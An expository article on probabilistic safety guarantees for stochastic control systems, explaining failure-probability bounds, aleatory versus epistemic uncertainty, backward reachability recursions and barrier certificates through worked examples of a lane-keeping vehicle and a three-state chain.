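# What Probabilistic Safety Guarantees Promise in Stochastic Environments

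## The parts of a probabilistic safety guarantee

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a mathematical statement about a system that chance affects. Such guarantees share one form: for every starting state in a given set, the probability under model M of entering the unsafe set U within the horizon T is at most ε. Control engineers and computer scientists prove statements of this kind about vehicles, drones and other machines whose surroundings they cannot fully predict. In symbols, with x(t) for the state at time t and X₀ for the set of starting states:

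P_M( x(t) ∈ U for some t ≤ T, given x(0) = x₀ ) ≤ ε, for every x₀ in X₀

Prajna (2005) explains in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* why engineers usually cannot prove that a system under random disturbance can never fail. Most random inputs have no hard upper limit, so a worst-case check, which allows for every possible input, classifies systems as unsafe even when they would hardly ever fail. Simulation cannot rule out failure either, because a system with a continuous state has infinitely many possible behaviours and a tester can run only some of them. The remaining option is to prove that failure is unlikely and show how unlikely it is.

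### A vehicle in its lane

Consider a vehicle with automatic steering that corrects its course once per time step. Its offset is its distance in metres from the centre of the lane, positive to the left and negative to the right. The model is

next offset = 0.9 × current offset + noise

The steering removes a tenth of the offset at each step, and the noise represents gusts, ruts and small steering errors. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 metres. About two pushes in three move the vehicle by less than 0.1 metres, about one in twenty moves it by more than 0.2 metres, and a push of any size is possible. The vehicle starts at offset 0 and fails if its offset reaches 1 metre on either side within the horizon of 100 steps.

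The *state* is everything about the system and its surroundings that the model tracks at one moment, here a single number. The *transition law* gives the probability of each next state, given the current one. From an offset of 0.5, the next offset follows a bell curve centred on 0.45 with standard deviation 0.1. A *path* is one complete history of states. If the first three pushes are +0.12, −0.05 and +0.20, the path begins 0, 0.12, 0.058, 0.252. Applying the transition law at each step determines the probability of each collection of paths. The *failure probability* is the total probability of the paths that touch the *unsafe set* at least once within the horizon. A path that reaches 1.02 at step 40 counts as a failure even if it is back at 0.3 by step 60.

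*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) writes the general case in the same way. The next state is a fixed function of the current state and noise drawn independently from the same distribution at each step. Independence is a substantial assumption, because a strong gust of real wind makes another more likely soon after. To model this, one has to add the wind speed to the state alongside the offset, because the system is a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

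Guarantees also differ in their *horizon*. Prajna and Oumer and colleagues both bound the probability of *ever* reaching the unsafe set, whereas the lane guarantee lapses after step 100. A model in steps also records the state only at the steps, so it can miss an unsafe state between them. The first example in Oumer and colleagues uses a system similar to the lane vehicle, where the next state = 0.5 × current state + noise of standard deviation 0.05. It starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe band runs from 1.6 to 1.9. The first step takes the state to somewhere near 1.0 to 1.15, skipping the band. A physical quantity that moves continuously, such as a temperature, would pass through the band on the way.

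The same example shows that ε can be far larger than the failure probability. Even from 2.3, the state lands in the band on the first step only if the noise exceeds nine standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹. Later steps add almost nothing, because the state is by then further below the band and, by the convention of Oumer and colleagues, the process stops once it leaves the interval from 0 to 3. Yet the standard method gave them a *certified bound* of 0.994, which is a number proved to be at least as large as the failure probability. Two more elaborate searches for a proof lowered the bound to 0.892 and then to 0.611. All three bounds are correct for the same system, so a large ε may reflect either a dangerous system or a weak proof, and we can't tell which from ε alone.

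### "For every" comes before the probability

The words "for every starting state" stand outside the probability, so the probability covers only what happens after the starting state is chosen. The bound must hold for the worst starting state, however it was chosen. Prajna also gives a second form for cases in which a probability distribution over the starting states is available. In that form, the bound applies to the average over starting states.

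The average failure probability across starts can be far lower than the probability for the worst start. Suppose that 99 trips in 100 begin near the lane centre, with a failure probability of 0.0001, and the other begins close to the edge, with a failure probability of 0.05. The average is about 0.0006, but a guarantee for every start needs an ε of at least 0.05. The average may be the right figure for an insurer with a large fleet, provided that the mix of starts doesn't change. It is of little use to a passenger whose trip begins close to the edge, and of no use against someone who can choose where trips begin. The distinction makes no difference in the lane example above, where 0 is the only starting state, but it would matter if trips could start at, for example, any offset between −0.2 and 0.2.

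"For every" can range over other things than starts, and engineers use it in this way to deal with what they do not know.

### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty can be aleatoric (or aleatory), meaning it comes from chance, such as a gust of wind that pushes the vehicle sideways, or epistemic, meaning it comes from ignorance, such as not knowing how windy the road is. ε accounts only for chance. In the lane example, it limits the probability of failure when pushes have a standard deviation of 0.1, but it doesn't account for whether 0.1 is the right figure for this road.

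Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, illustrate the difference with a drone. Weather records can supply probabilities for the wind. The mass of the drone, however, is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms, and nothing favours one value over another. They decline to invent a distribution for it. Their controller has to reach its goal without leaving the safe region, with at least a stated probability, *for every* mass in the range. Chance stays inside the probability and ignorance goes in front of it. (They also estimate the noise from samples, which brings in a separate confidence level for the sampling.)

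The other option is to put a probability on the unknown quantity as well. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) accepts this when the likelihoods of the possible values are known, as Bayesian methods assume. The resulting figure is an average over those values and may not match the failure rate under any of them. Suppose a road is either calm, with almost no failures, or windy, with a failure probability of 0.02 per trip, and an engineer thinks the two are equally likely. The average failure probability is about 0.01, which implies ten failures in a thousand independent trips. But the road will probably produce either almost none or about twenty. Chance variation between trips averages out over a large number of them, but an error about the road does not, because it affects every trip.

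Structural engineers have long worked with this problem. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider a structure whose strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, under a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4, both Gaussian. The probability that the load exceeds the strength is 0.0027. This calculation assumes that all four parameters are known exactly, but in practice engineers estimate them from limited data. If the mean load were 25, the probability would be about 0.010, nearly four times as high. Li and colleagues want analysts to keep uncertainty from randomness (aleatory) separate from uncertainty due to limited knowledge (epistemic), because mixing them can bias the analysis and mislead readers.

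The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and is clear only within a given one. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss, the textbook case of chance, would be more predictable to someone who knew the coin's full physical state. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) draw the line pragmatically, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) is more critical, arguing that machine-learning researchers use the two terms for more distinct concepts than two terms can express.

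The pragmatic distinction is enough for reading a guarantee. A reader can check whether each uncertain quantity in the model appears as a random draw, as a range that the "for every" covers, or as a constant. The constants need the closest look. The 0.9 and the 0.1 in the lane model are both constants, and ε does not account for any doubt about them.

### What ε does not measure

ε concerns entry into U and nothing else. A vehicle that stops dead in the middle of its lane has an offset of 0 and meets the specification perfectly, though the car behind may run into it. The same goes for a passenger whom a violent steering correction injures. Whoever wrote down the unsafe set decided which harms would count, and a smaller ε does nothing about the others.

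ε bounds the probability of failure in the lane model, which can differ from the share of trips that will end in failure on real roads. That share may be far lower, since ε is only an upper bound, or higher, since real vehicles have punctures and the model leaves them out. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports that structural engineers still disagree about what a failure probability means after more than fifty years of using them. Some take a building's failure probability to be the average number of collapses among similar buildings over a period, while Bayesians take it as a degree of belief. Many in structural reliability call it "nominal", meaning that it is conditional on a model and the available observations. ε is nominal in this sense. The proof makes it certain that the bound holds in the model, but doesn't show how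 well the model represents the road.

ε bounds the failure probability under the model M, so it is not a degree of belief that the system is safe, either. An engineer can accept a proof that this probability is at most one in a million and still think it quite possible that M omits the crosswind on bridges. Her confidence in the vehicle has to account for that doubt and any doubt about the reasoning itself, so it may be much lower than the proof alone would suggest.

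### Where the method comes from

The mathematics goes back to the 1960s, when the American control theorist Harold Kushner adapted a tool that Aleksandr Lyapunov had devised for systems without noise. Lyapunov's tool is a function of the state, rather like an energy, that falls along every path and so proves that the system settles down. Under noise no such function falls every time, so Kushner required only that it not rise on average, and derived from this a limit on the probability that a path ever strays far. His report *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls* uses the limit to compare controllers. A related article, *On the stability of stochastic dynamical systems*, appeared in 1965, according to Brown University's list of his publications, and a book followed in 1967. In *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, Kushner (1974) likened the function's successive values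 to a gambler's fortunes in an unfair game, and stressed that a check on single steps yields conclusions about whole paths. Finding a suitable function was still hard until Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas automated the search in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) and a longer journal article, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007). For systems described by polynomials, they used convex optimisation to find both the function, which they named a barrier certificate, and the bound. Prajna's thesis presents this as the first computational method to give a verifiable upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set. Their bound had no time limit, and its conditions could be too strict to meet, so *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*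 (2019) returned to a bound of Kushner's for finite horizons. Researchers have since applied the method to controllers learned by training a neural network. According to Badings and colleagues, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) train the controller and its certificate together, for systems in which chance is the only uncertainty. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, cited alongside Kushner in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), use a neural network as the barrier function itself. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), which deals with noise of unknown distribution, still cites both Kushner's book and the barrier-certificate papers.

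## The probability of reaching an unsafe state

In a system without noise, reachability is a yes-or-no question, because the starting state determines whether the system ever enters the unsafe set. With noise, the same start leads to many possible paths, some of which enter the unsafe set, so the answer becomes a probability. This failure probability, written p(x₀) for a path starting at x₀, must be at most ε. The probability that the state is safe at every step from 0 to T is 1 − p(x₀). For a set of possible starts, *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) uses the lowest of these safety probabilities, which matches a guarantee that holds for every start in the set.

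Adding up the failing paths one by one is out of the question, since even a system with three states has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible histories over 100 steps. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, compute the probability by working backwards from the end of the horizon, a technique known as dynamic programming. Let Wₙ(x) be the *failure value* of state x with n steps left, meaning the probability that a path now at x is unsafe already or becomes unsafe within n steps. Then:

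- Wₙ(x) = 1 if x is in U, for every n
- W₀(x) = 0 if x is outside U
- Wₙ(x) = the expected value of Wₙ₋₁(next state) if x is outside U and n is at least 1

The third line works because the system is a Markov process. The chance of failing later depends only on the next state, so we can average the failure values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. After T rounds, W_T(x₀) equals p(x₀), and W_T also gives the failure probability for every other starting state.

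### A chain with three states

Suppose a cruder model of the vehicle has only three states: in the centre of the lane, at the edge and out of the lane. Being out of the lane is the unsafe state. At each step, a vehicle in the centre stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to the edge with probability 0.1. A vehicle at the edge returns to the centre with probability 0.5, stays at the edge with probability 0.3 and leaves the lane with probability 0.2. A vehicle that is out of the lane always returns to the edge at the next step.

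| Steps left | Centre | Edge | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.288 | 1 |

Each row follows from the one above it. With two steps left, the value at the edge is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.26. With three steps left, the value at the centre is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.044. Adding up the paths directly gives the same value, since three paths from the centre leave the lane within three steps, with probabilities 0.02, 0.018 and 0.006.

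### Unsafe at one moment, unsafe at any moment

The probability that this vehicle is out of its lane *at* step 3 is 0.024. The difference from 0.044 is 0.020, the probability that the vehicle leaves at step 2 and is back at the edge by step 3. Someone who inspected only the final state would count that trip as safe.

The discrepancy disappears if the model makes a vehicle that leaves the lane stay out for good. Being out at step 3 is then the same as having left by then, and both probabilities are 0.044. In *A two-step scheme for approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, Abate, Katoen and colleagues make unsafe states permanent in this way so that standard software for finite chains can compute the answer.

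Without such a change, the single-step probabilities do not determine the failure probability. Suppose a system is unsafe with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps. If 1% of runs are unsafe at every step and the rest are always safe, the failure probability is 0.01. If the steps are independent, it is about 0.63, and if every run is unsafe at exactly one step, it is 1. In general, the single-step probabilities only show that the failure probability is at least the largest of them and at most their sum.

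The sum is often good enough when each term is tiny, as it is for the lane vehicle with its limit of 1 metre. At each step, the steering multiplies the variance of the offset (the square of its standard deviation) by 0.9² = 0.81, and the noise adds 0.1² = 0.01. The variance therefore levels off at 0.01/0.19, or about 0.0526, which makes the long-run standard deviation about 0.229 metres. The limit is 1/0.229, or about 4.36, standard deviations from the centre. The probability that a Gaussian quantity is at least that far from its mean, in either direction, is about 0.000013. Since the vehicle starts at 0, the offset's standard deviation is always below its long-run value, so the chance of being over the limit at any step is also below the long-run probability. Adding up 100 steps gives a failure probability of at most about 0.0013, or one trip in 770.

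The true figure is somewhat lower than 0.0013. The early steps are nearly free of risk, so using the actual spread at each step lowers the sum to about 0.0011. Steps over the limit also come in runs, because a vehicle at 1.05 metres is likely to still be near the limit one step later. About three in ten steps over the limit come right after another, so counting only the first step of each run lowers the sum to about 0.0008. But 0.0013 is the easiest of these figures to check and is a good reference value for other methods.

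### From the exact value to a computed one

This estimate relied on the fact that in a linear system with Gaussian noise, the offset at each step is Gaussian. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) includes a similar system, with noise of 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.8 or 1.2, whose distribution at each step also has an exact formula. The failure probability has no such formula, because calculating it requires removing the paths that have already failed, and the distribution of the remaining paths is no longer Gaussian. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that exact safety probabilities generally cannot be computed even for simple linear systems. The recursion is still correct, but it requires an expected value at each of infinitely many offsets.

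The usual remedy is to divide the safe range into a grid of small cells, pick a point in each to represent the whole cell, and compute the probability of moving from that point into every other cell. This gives a finite chain like the one above, only larger, and the same recursion works on it.

Abate, Katoen and colleagues bound the error that the grid introduces. Let δ be the width of the largest cell and K a limit on how steeply the failure value can change between states. Replacing a state by its cell's point then shifts the value by at most Kδ. This happens once per step, so over T steps the computed probability is off by at most TKδ. The certified bound is the computed failure probability plus this maximum error. If a grid gave 0.0008 for the lane vehicle with an error of at most 0.0001, the certified bound would be 0.0009.

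For the lane vehicle, the formula for K multiplies the width of the safe range, 2 metres, by the steepest slope of the transition law's density, which gives about 44. Keeping the error below 0.0001 over 100 steps would then require about 87 million cells, each about 23 nanometres wide. That is an absurd number for such a simple system, and it is so high mostly because the error bound is loose. A far coarser grid would probably give nearly the right answer, but this formula could not be used to prove it. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) uses a formula based on the total change in the density instead of its steepest slope, which reduces the number of cells to about 14 million. The software tool *FAUST²* (2014) starts with a coarse grid and refines it. Because tighter error bounds take longer to compute, it shows the user an estimated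 running time and lets them choose whether to go ahead.

A designer can also design the controller to account for the error. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) does this for a quadcopter by bounding how far apart two flights can drift if they start in the same cell and experience the same noise.

The harder problem is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. At 1,000 cells per quantity, the offset alone needs 1,000 cells, the offset and the wind speed together need a million, and six quantities need 10¹⁸. A sharper analysis of the error term does little to limit this growth. This growth is the main reason for using barrier certificates, which bound the same recursion with a single function and need no grid, but give a looser bound.

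### Best and worst controllers

So far the steering has followed a fixed rule. When a controller can choose between actions, the third line of the recursion takes the smallest expected value over the available actions. The result is the failure probability under the best possible controller, which always picks an action that achieves this minimum. Taking the largest expected value instead gives the failure probability under the worst controller.

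In the three-state chain, suppose a vehicle at the edge can either steer back, with the probabilities given earlier, or hold its course. If it holds, it stays at the edge with probability 0.85 and leaves the road with probability 0.15. With one step left, holding is safer, with a failure probability of 0.15 against 0.2 for steering back. With two steps left, steering back is safer, at 0.245 against 0.278, because a vehicle that holds is likely to still be at the edge on the next step. From the centre, with three steps left, the best controller fails with probability 0.038 and the worst with probability 0.050. Always steering back gives 0.044, as before.

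Abate, Prandini and colleagues found a similar end effect in a larger problem. Their controller has to keep two rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours, while the outside temperature is 6 °C and only one heater can run at a time. It decides every ten minutes, and a command to switch takes effect as intended only 80% of the time. The best rule was almost the same at every step except the last few. The range of starting temperatures from which the best controller meets a required level of safety shrinks as that level rises from 0.5 to 0.97. The simulated runs that failed had started close to the limits of the permitted range.

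The probability computed for the best controller shows what is achievable, but it is a guarantee only for a system that uses that controller. If a person may take over the steering, or the controller may change later, the relevant probability is the one for the worst controller. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, express the difference logically as whether *there is* a controller that meets the requirement or *every* controller meets it. In an intermediate case, the controller faces an opponent. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, treat this as a game in which the controller has to do well against the worst the opponent can do.

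Minimising a cost subject to a required safety probability can produce a policy that fails more often than it needs to. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision. One action has zero cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the safety probability must be at least 0.25, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to toss a coin between them. This meets the requirement exactly but fails three times in four, whereas always taking the second action would fail only half the time. In the paper's simulation of a delivery robot that had to succeed with probability 0.6, the standard method likewise produced a controller that sometimes gave up on the delivery. Schmid and colleagues remove the incentive by counting only the costs of safe runs. A stated ε is therefore not a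 reliable measure of how hard a system tries to avoid failure, since an optimiser may allow failures up to that limit to reduce cost.

### Reaching a target before failing

Many systems must reach a target as well as stay safe. A *reach-avoid* problem is to find the probability that a system reaches a target set within the horizon without entering the unsafe set first. Sean Summers and John Lygeros extended the recursion to such problems in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010). The value is now the probability of success. It is 1 on the target, 0 on the unsafe set, and elsewhere the expected value one step later. At the end of the horizon, every state outside the target has the value 0.

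Suppose the vehicle starts at the edge, can only steer back, and has three steps to reach the centre. Its chance of success is 0.5 with one step left, 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 with two, and 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.695 with three. Over the three steps, it leaves the lane before reaching the centre with probability 0.278 and is still at the edge when time runs out with probability 0.027. One minus a reach-avoid probability therefore includes both accidents and delays, so a reader who wants the accident rate has to ask for it separately.

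Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization*, compute an upper bound on the success probability of any controller. For certain systems, their method avoids the grid and handles problems with more than 20 dimensions. A designer can use the bound to see how much a controller might be improved, but a safety guarantee requires a lower bound on the success probability.

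### When the controller cannot see the state

The recursion for the best controller assumes that the exact state is available to the controller when it acts. Real controllers rely on cameras and other sensors, which have errors. Lesser and Oishi (2014) warn in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* that wrongly assuming perfect information can lead to overestimating the probability of staying safe.

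Suppose the lane vehicle's camera measures the offset with an independent error at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The steering then removes a tenth of the measured offset, which adds a tenth of the camera's error to the vehicle's motion. The total noise per step rises only from 0.1 to about 0.112 metres, but the limit is now 3.9 long-run standard deviations from the centre instead of 4.36, and adding up 100 steps gives 0.0097 instead of 0.0013. An analyst who left out the camera error would report a figure more than seven times too low, even with the wind and steering modelled perfectly.

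A better controller would combine many measurements before acting. Lesser and Oishi let it use all its measurements and past actions, condensed into an *information state*, which is in effect a distribution over the system's possible positions. Since a failure cannot be undone, the controller should plan for the histories in which it has not yet failed. The information state therefore has to keep track of those histories as well, which an ordinary best estimate of the position does not do.

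The backward recursion then works on information states instead of states, and Lesser and Oishi prove that it gives the right answer. They leave the approximations needed to compute that answer to further work. If the lane is divided into 1,000 cells, a vehicle's known position is one of 1,000 possibilities, whereas a distribution over those cells takes 999 numbers to describe, and each number would need its own grid.

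## Barrier certificates and martingale bounds

A barrier certificate uses one function of the state, written as a formula, instead of the grid. An engineer checks how this function changes on average over a single step, and from that gets a bound on the probability that a path ever fails. The single-step check bounds the whole path because of an inequality about gambling that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

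### Ville's inequality

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value, whatever has happened so far. A gambler's fortune is a supermartingale if every bet is fair or favours the house. By Ville's inequality, if a supermartingale starts at m and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most m.

Suppose a gambler has 25 pence, cannot borrow and wants a pound. She can stake everything on a fair coin toss and, if she wins, do the same again, which gets her to a pound with probability 1/4. By Ville's inequality, no other strategy of fair bets does better, however long she plays. To see why, suppose some strategy reached a pound with probability 0.3, and she stopped as soon as she had it. She would then have at least 30 pence on average, since she can never have less than nothing. But fair bets cannot raise her average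 above the 25 pence she started with.

The proof is the same argument in symbols. Let M₀ = m, M₁, M₂ and so on be the successive values, and freeze the sequence at the first value that is 1 or more. A frozen value no longer changes, so the frozen sequence is still a supermartingale and its expected value after n steps is at most m. If the original sequence has reached 1 by step n, the frozen value is at least 1. Otherwise it is at least 0. Therefore

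P(M reaches 1 by step n) ≤ E[frozen value at step n] ≤ m

The right-hand side is the same for every n, so m also bounds the probability of ever reaching 1.

The ban on borrowing is essential. With unlimited credit, the gambler could stake 75 pence and, after each loss, raise the stake so that winning the next bet would bring her to a pound. With probability 1 she would eventually win a bet and reach a pound, even though every bet was fair.

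Ville's inequality also gives a much stronger bound than checking each step separately. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a nonnegative quantity is at least 1 by its expected value, which gives m for any one step. Adding these bounds over 100 steps gives 100m, whereas Ville's inequality gives m for all 100 steps together.

### From the inequality to a certificate

To apply this to safety, we need a function B of the state that plays the part of the gambler's fortune, with every unsafe state worth a pound or more. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas set out the conditions for continuous time in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, building on Ville's inequality. For a system that moves in steps, they become:

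- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in the unsafe set U
- B(x) ≤ ε for every x in the set of starting states X₀
- E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) for every current state x outside U

The fourth is the *expected-decrease condition*, although it also allows the expected value to stay level. If we freeze a path starting at x₀ in X₀ when it first enters U, the values of B along it form a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at B(x₀). B is at least 1 on U, so the probability of ever entering U is at most B(x₀), which is at most ε.

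The fourth condition concerns a single step from a single state, but it yields a claim about paths because it holds at every safe state. Wherever the first step leads, the expected value after the second step is no higher than the value there. Averaging over the possible first steps shows that the expected value after two steps is at most the expected value after one, and the same argument extends to any number of steps. The argument fails if the expected value rises at even one safe state, including one the system rarely visits.

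In continuous time there is no next step, so the condition limits the expected *rate* of change of B. For a one-dimensional state that drifts at rate f(x) under noise of strength σ(x), the version in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* reduces to

B′(x) f(x) + ½ σ(x)² B″(x) ≤ 0

The first term is the change in B due to the drift. The second is the effect of the noise, which raises B on average wherever B curves upwards, because a push in one direction raises B more than an equal push in the other direction lowers it.

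That version also stops the process when it leaves the modelled region, so a path that leaves before entering U but enters it later does not count as a failure. The lane model avoids this gap because it treats every offset of 1 metre or more as unsafe.

### Letting the certificate rise

No useful certificate of this kind exists for the lane vehicle. Its noise never dies away, so the vehicle eventually leaves the lane with probability 1. B(0) must therefore be at least 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Over a finite horizon, a certificate whose expected value rises slightly at each step can still give a useful bound.

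Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, call a function a *c-martingale* if its expected value rises by at most c per step. The expected-decrease condition becomes

E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) + c for every x outside U

and the failure probability over T steps is at most B(x₀) + cT. To derive this, add to B an allowance of c for each step still to come:

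M(t) = B(x(t)) + c(T − t)

At each step, the expected value of B rises by at most c while the allowance falls by c, so M is a supermartingale. M starts at B(x₀) + cT, stays nonnegative within the horizon, and is at least 1 when the path enters U. By Ville's inequality, the probability of entering U within the horizon is therefore at most B(x₀) + cT. If the permitted rise varies from step to step, as Steinhardt and Tedrake allow, the sum of the rises replaces cT.

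For the three-state chain from the previous section, let B be 0 in the centre of the lane, 0.25 at the edge and 1 out of the lane. From the centre, the expected next value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. From the edge, it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.275. The expected rise is 0.025 from either state, so the bound on the failure probability over three steps from the centre is 3 × 0.025 = 0.075, compared with an exact probability of 0.044.

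The additive bound grows in a straight line and reaches 1 for this chain after 40 steps. A different rule avoids that. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, use a condition that they trace to Kushner:

E[B(next state)] ≤ αB(x) + β for every x outside U

Here β is at least 0 and below 1. If α is no greater than 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

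1 − (1 − B(x₀))(1 − β)^T

For the derivation, think of 1 − B as the margin left before failure. Since B is nonnegative and α ≤ 1 − β, the expected next value is at most (1 − β)B(x) + β. The expected next margin is therefore at least (1 − β) times the current one. Now define

N(t) = 1 − (1 − B(x(t)))(1 − β)^(T − t)

After each step, the expected margin is at least 1 − β times the current margin. The exponent falls by one, which offsets any expected decrease, so N is a supermartingale. N is nonnegative because B is, and it is at least 1 wherever B is at least 1. Ville's inequality therefore bounds the failure probability by N(0), which is the expression above.

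If B(x₀) is 0, the bound equals the chance of at least one failure in T independent trials that each fail with probability β. The bound approaches 1 as the horizon grows but never reaches it. Steinhardt and Tedrake, whose bound is additive, acknowledge that Kushner's bound has the right long-run form, because the probability of surviving falls exponentially with time.

The multiplicative rule can give a tighter or looser bound than the additive rule, depending on the number of steps. For the chain, with the same B, the smallest β that works for the multiplicative rule is 1/30. Over 40 steps, the multiplicative bound is 0.74 and the additive bound is 1, while the exact failure probability is 0.64. Over three steps, the multiplicative bound is 0.097 and the additive bound is 0.075. Both bounds are proved, so an engineer can compute both and use the lower one. Santoyo and colleagues put the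 two rules in one theorem, with the additive rule as the case α = 1. For α above 1 − β but below 1, their bound is B(x₀)α^T + β(1 − α^T)/(1 − α).

### Three certificates for the lane vehicle

For the lane vehicle, the simplest candidate certificate is B(x) = x², which is 0 at the start and reaches 1 exactly at the limit of 1 metre. Its expected next value is

E[(0.9x + noise)²] = 0.81x² + 0.01

because the noise has mean 0 and variance 0.01. The expected change is 0.01 − 0.19x², which is largest at the centre, where it is 0.01. The additive rule with c = 0.01 and T = 100 gives 0 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. This is a vacuous bound.

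The same function also satisfies the multiplicative condition with α = 0.81 and β = 0.01, since 0.81 is below 0.99. The bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

For the third certificate, take B(x) = exp(8(x² − 1)). It equals 1 at the limit and is only 0.00034 at the centre. Gaussian noise allows an exact formula for the expected next value:

E[B(next offset)] = 1.091 × exp(7.714x² − 8)

The factor 1.091 is 1/√0.84, and 7.714 is 8 × 0.81/0.84, where 0.84 = 1 − 2 × 8 × 0.01. Subtracting B(x) from the expected next value of B gives the expected rise, which peaks at about 0.0000515 at an offset of about 0.42 metres. Over 100 steps, the additive rule gives 0.00034 + 100 × 0.0000515, or about 0.0055.

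| Certificate | Rule | Bound over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| x² | Additive | 1.0 |
| x² | Multiplicative | 0.63 |
| exp(8(x² − 1)) | Additive | 0.0055 |

All three rows use the same vehicle, noise and horizon. Even the smallest of the three bounds is more than four times the reference value of 0.0013 from the previous section.

The difference comes from the values the two functions take at ordinary offsets. At the long-run standard deviation of about 0.23 metres, x² is 0.053, about a twentieth of its value at failure, whereas the exponential function is about 0.0005. Large offsets are extremely rare under Gaussian noise, which x² doesn't reflect because it rises too slowly towards the limit. Steinhardt and Tedrake chose exponential certificates over polynomial ones for this reason. They keep the exponent quadratic because a cubic or higher term would make the expected value infinite under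 Gaussian noise. They also subtract a constant to make the function zero at the centre, which lowers the lane vehicle's bound slightly, to 0.0052.

Even within the exponential family, the bound depends heavily on a number unrelated to the vehicle. Replacing the 8 in the formula with 7 raises the bound to 0.0083, and replacing it with 9 raises it to 0.19. With 9, the function is so steep near the limit that its expected value rises sharply at an offset of about 0.89 metres. The additive rule counts this rise at every step, although the vehicle is hardly ever that far out.

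A certified bound thus depends on the certificate as well as the system. A reader who mistook 0.63 for the failure rate would expect the vehicle to leave its lane on nearly two trips in three, but it does so on fewer than one in 770. If the vehicle had to meet a limit of 0.01, an engineer could approve it using the exponential function but not using x² alone.

Steinhardt and Tedrake report a much wider gap between the bound and the likely failure probability for a pendulum balanced upright. For a fairly wide range of starting states, they certified a probability below one in a thousand that it would tilt more than 30 degrees within an hour (360,000 steps). Using a linearised model, they estimated actual probabilities as low as about 10⁻¹⁰. They consider the certificate close to the truth for practical purposes, because the range of starting states it covers is not much smaller than the range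 that is really safe. That is reasonable if the requirement is one failure in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the certificate could not show that the pendulum meets the requirement, even though it probably does so easily.

### A certificate as an upper bound on the recursion

The bounds also follow from the recursion itself, without any gambling. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, prove by induction that a certificate with its correction for the remaining steps is at least as large as the failure value at every stage. Let Wₙ(x) again be the failure value with n steps left. For the additive rule, the claim is that

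Wₙ(x) ≤ B(x) + cn for every state x

With no steps left, W₀ is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, and B is at least as large in both places. Now suppose the claim holds with n − 1 steps left. For a safe state,

Wₙ(x) = E[Wₙ₋₁(next state)] ≤ E[B(next state)] + c(n − 1) ≤ B(x) + cn

For an unsafe state, Wₙ is 1 and B is already at least 1. The claim therefore holds for every n, and setting n = T gives the additive bound again. The three-state chain shows the two quantities side by side, with c = 0.025:

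| Steps left | Centre, exact | Centre, bound | Edge, exact | Edge, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.075 | 0.288 | 0.325 |

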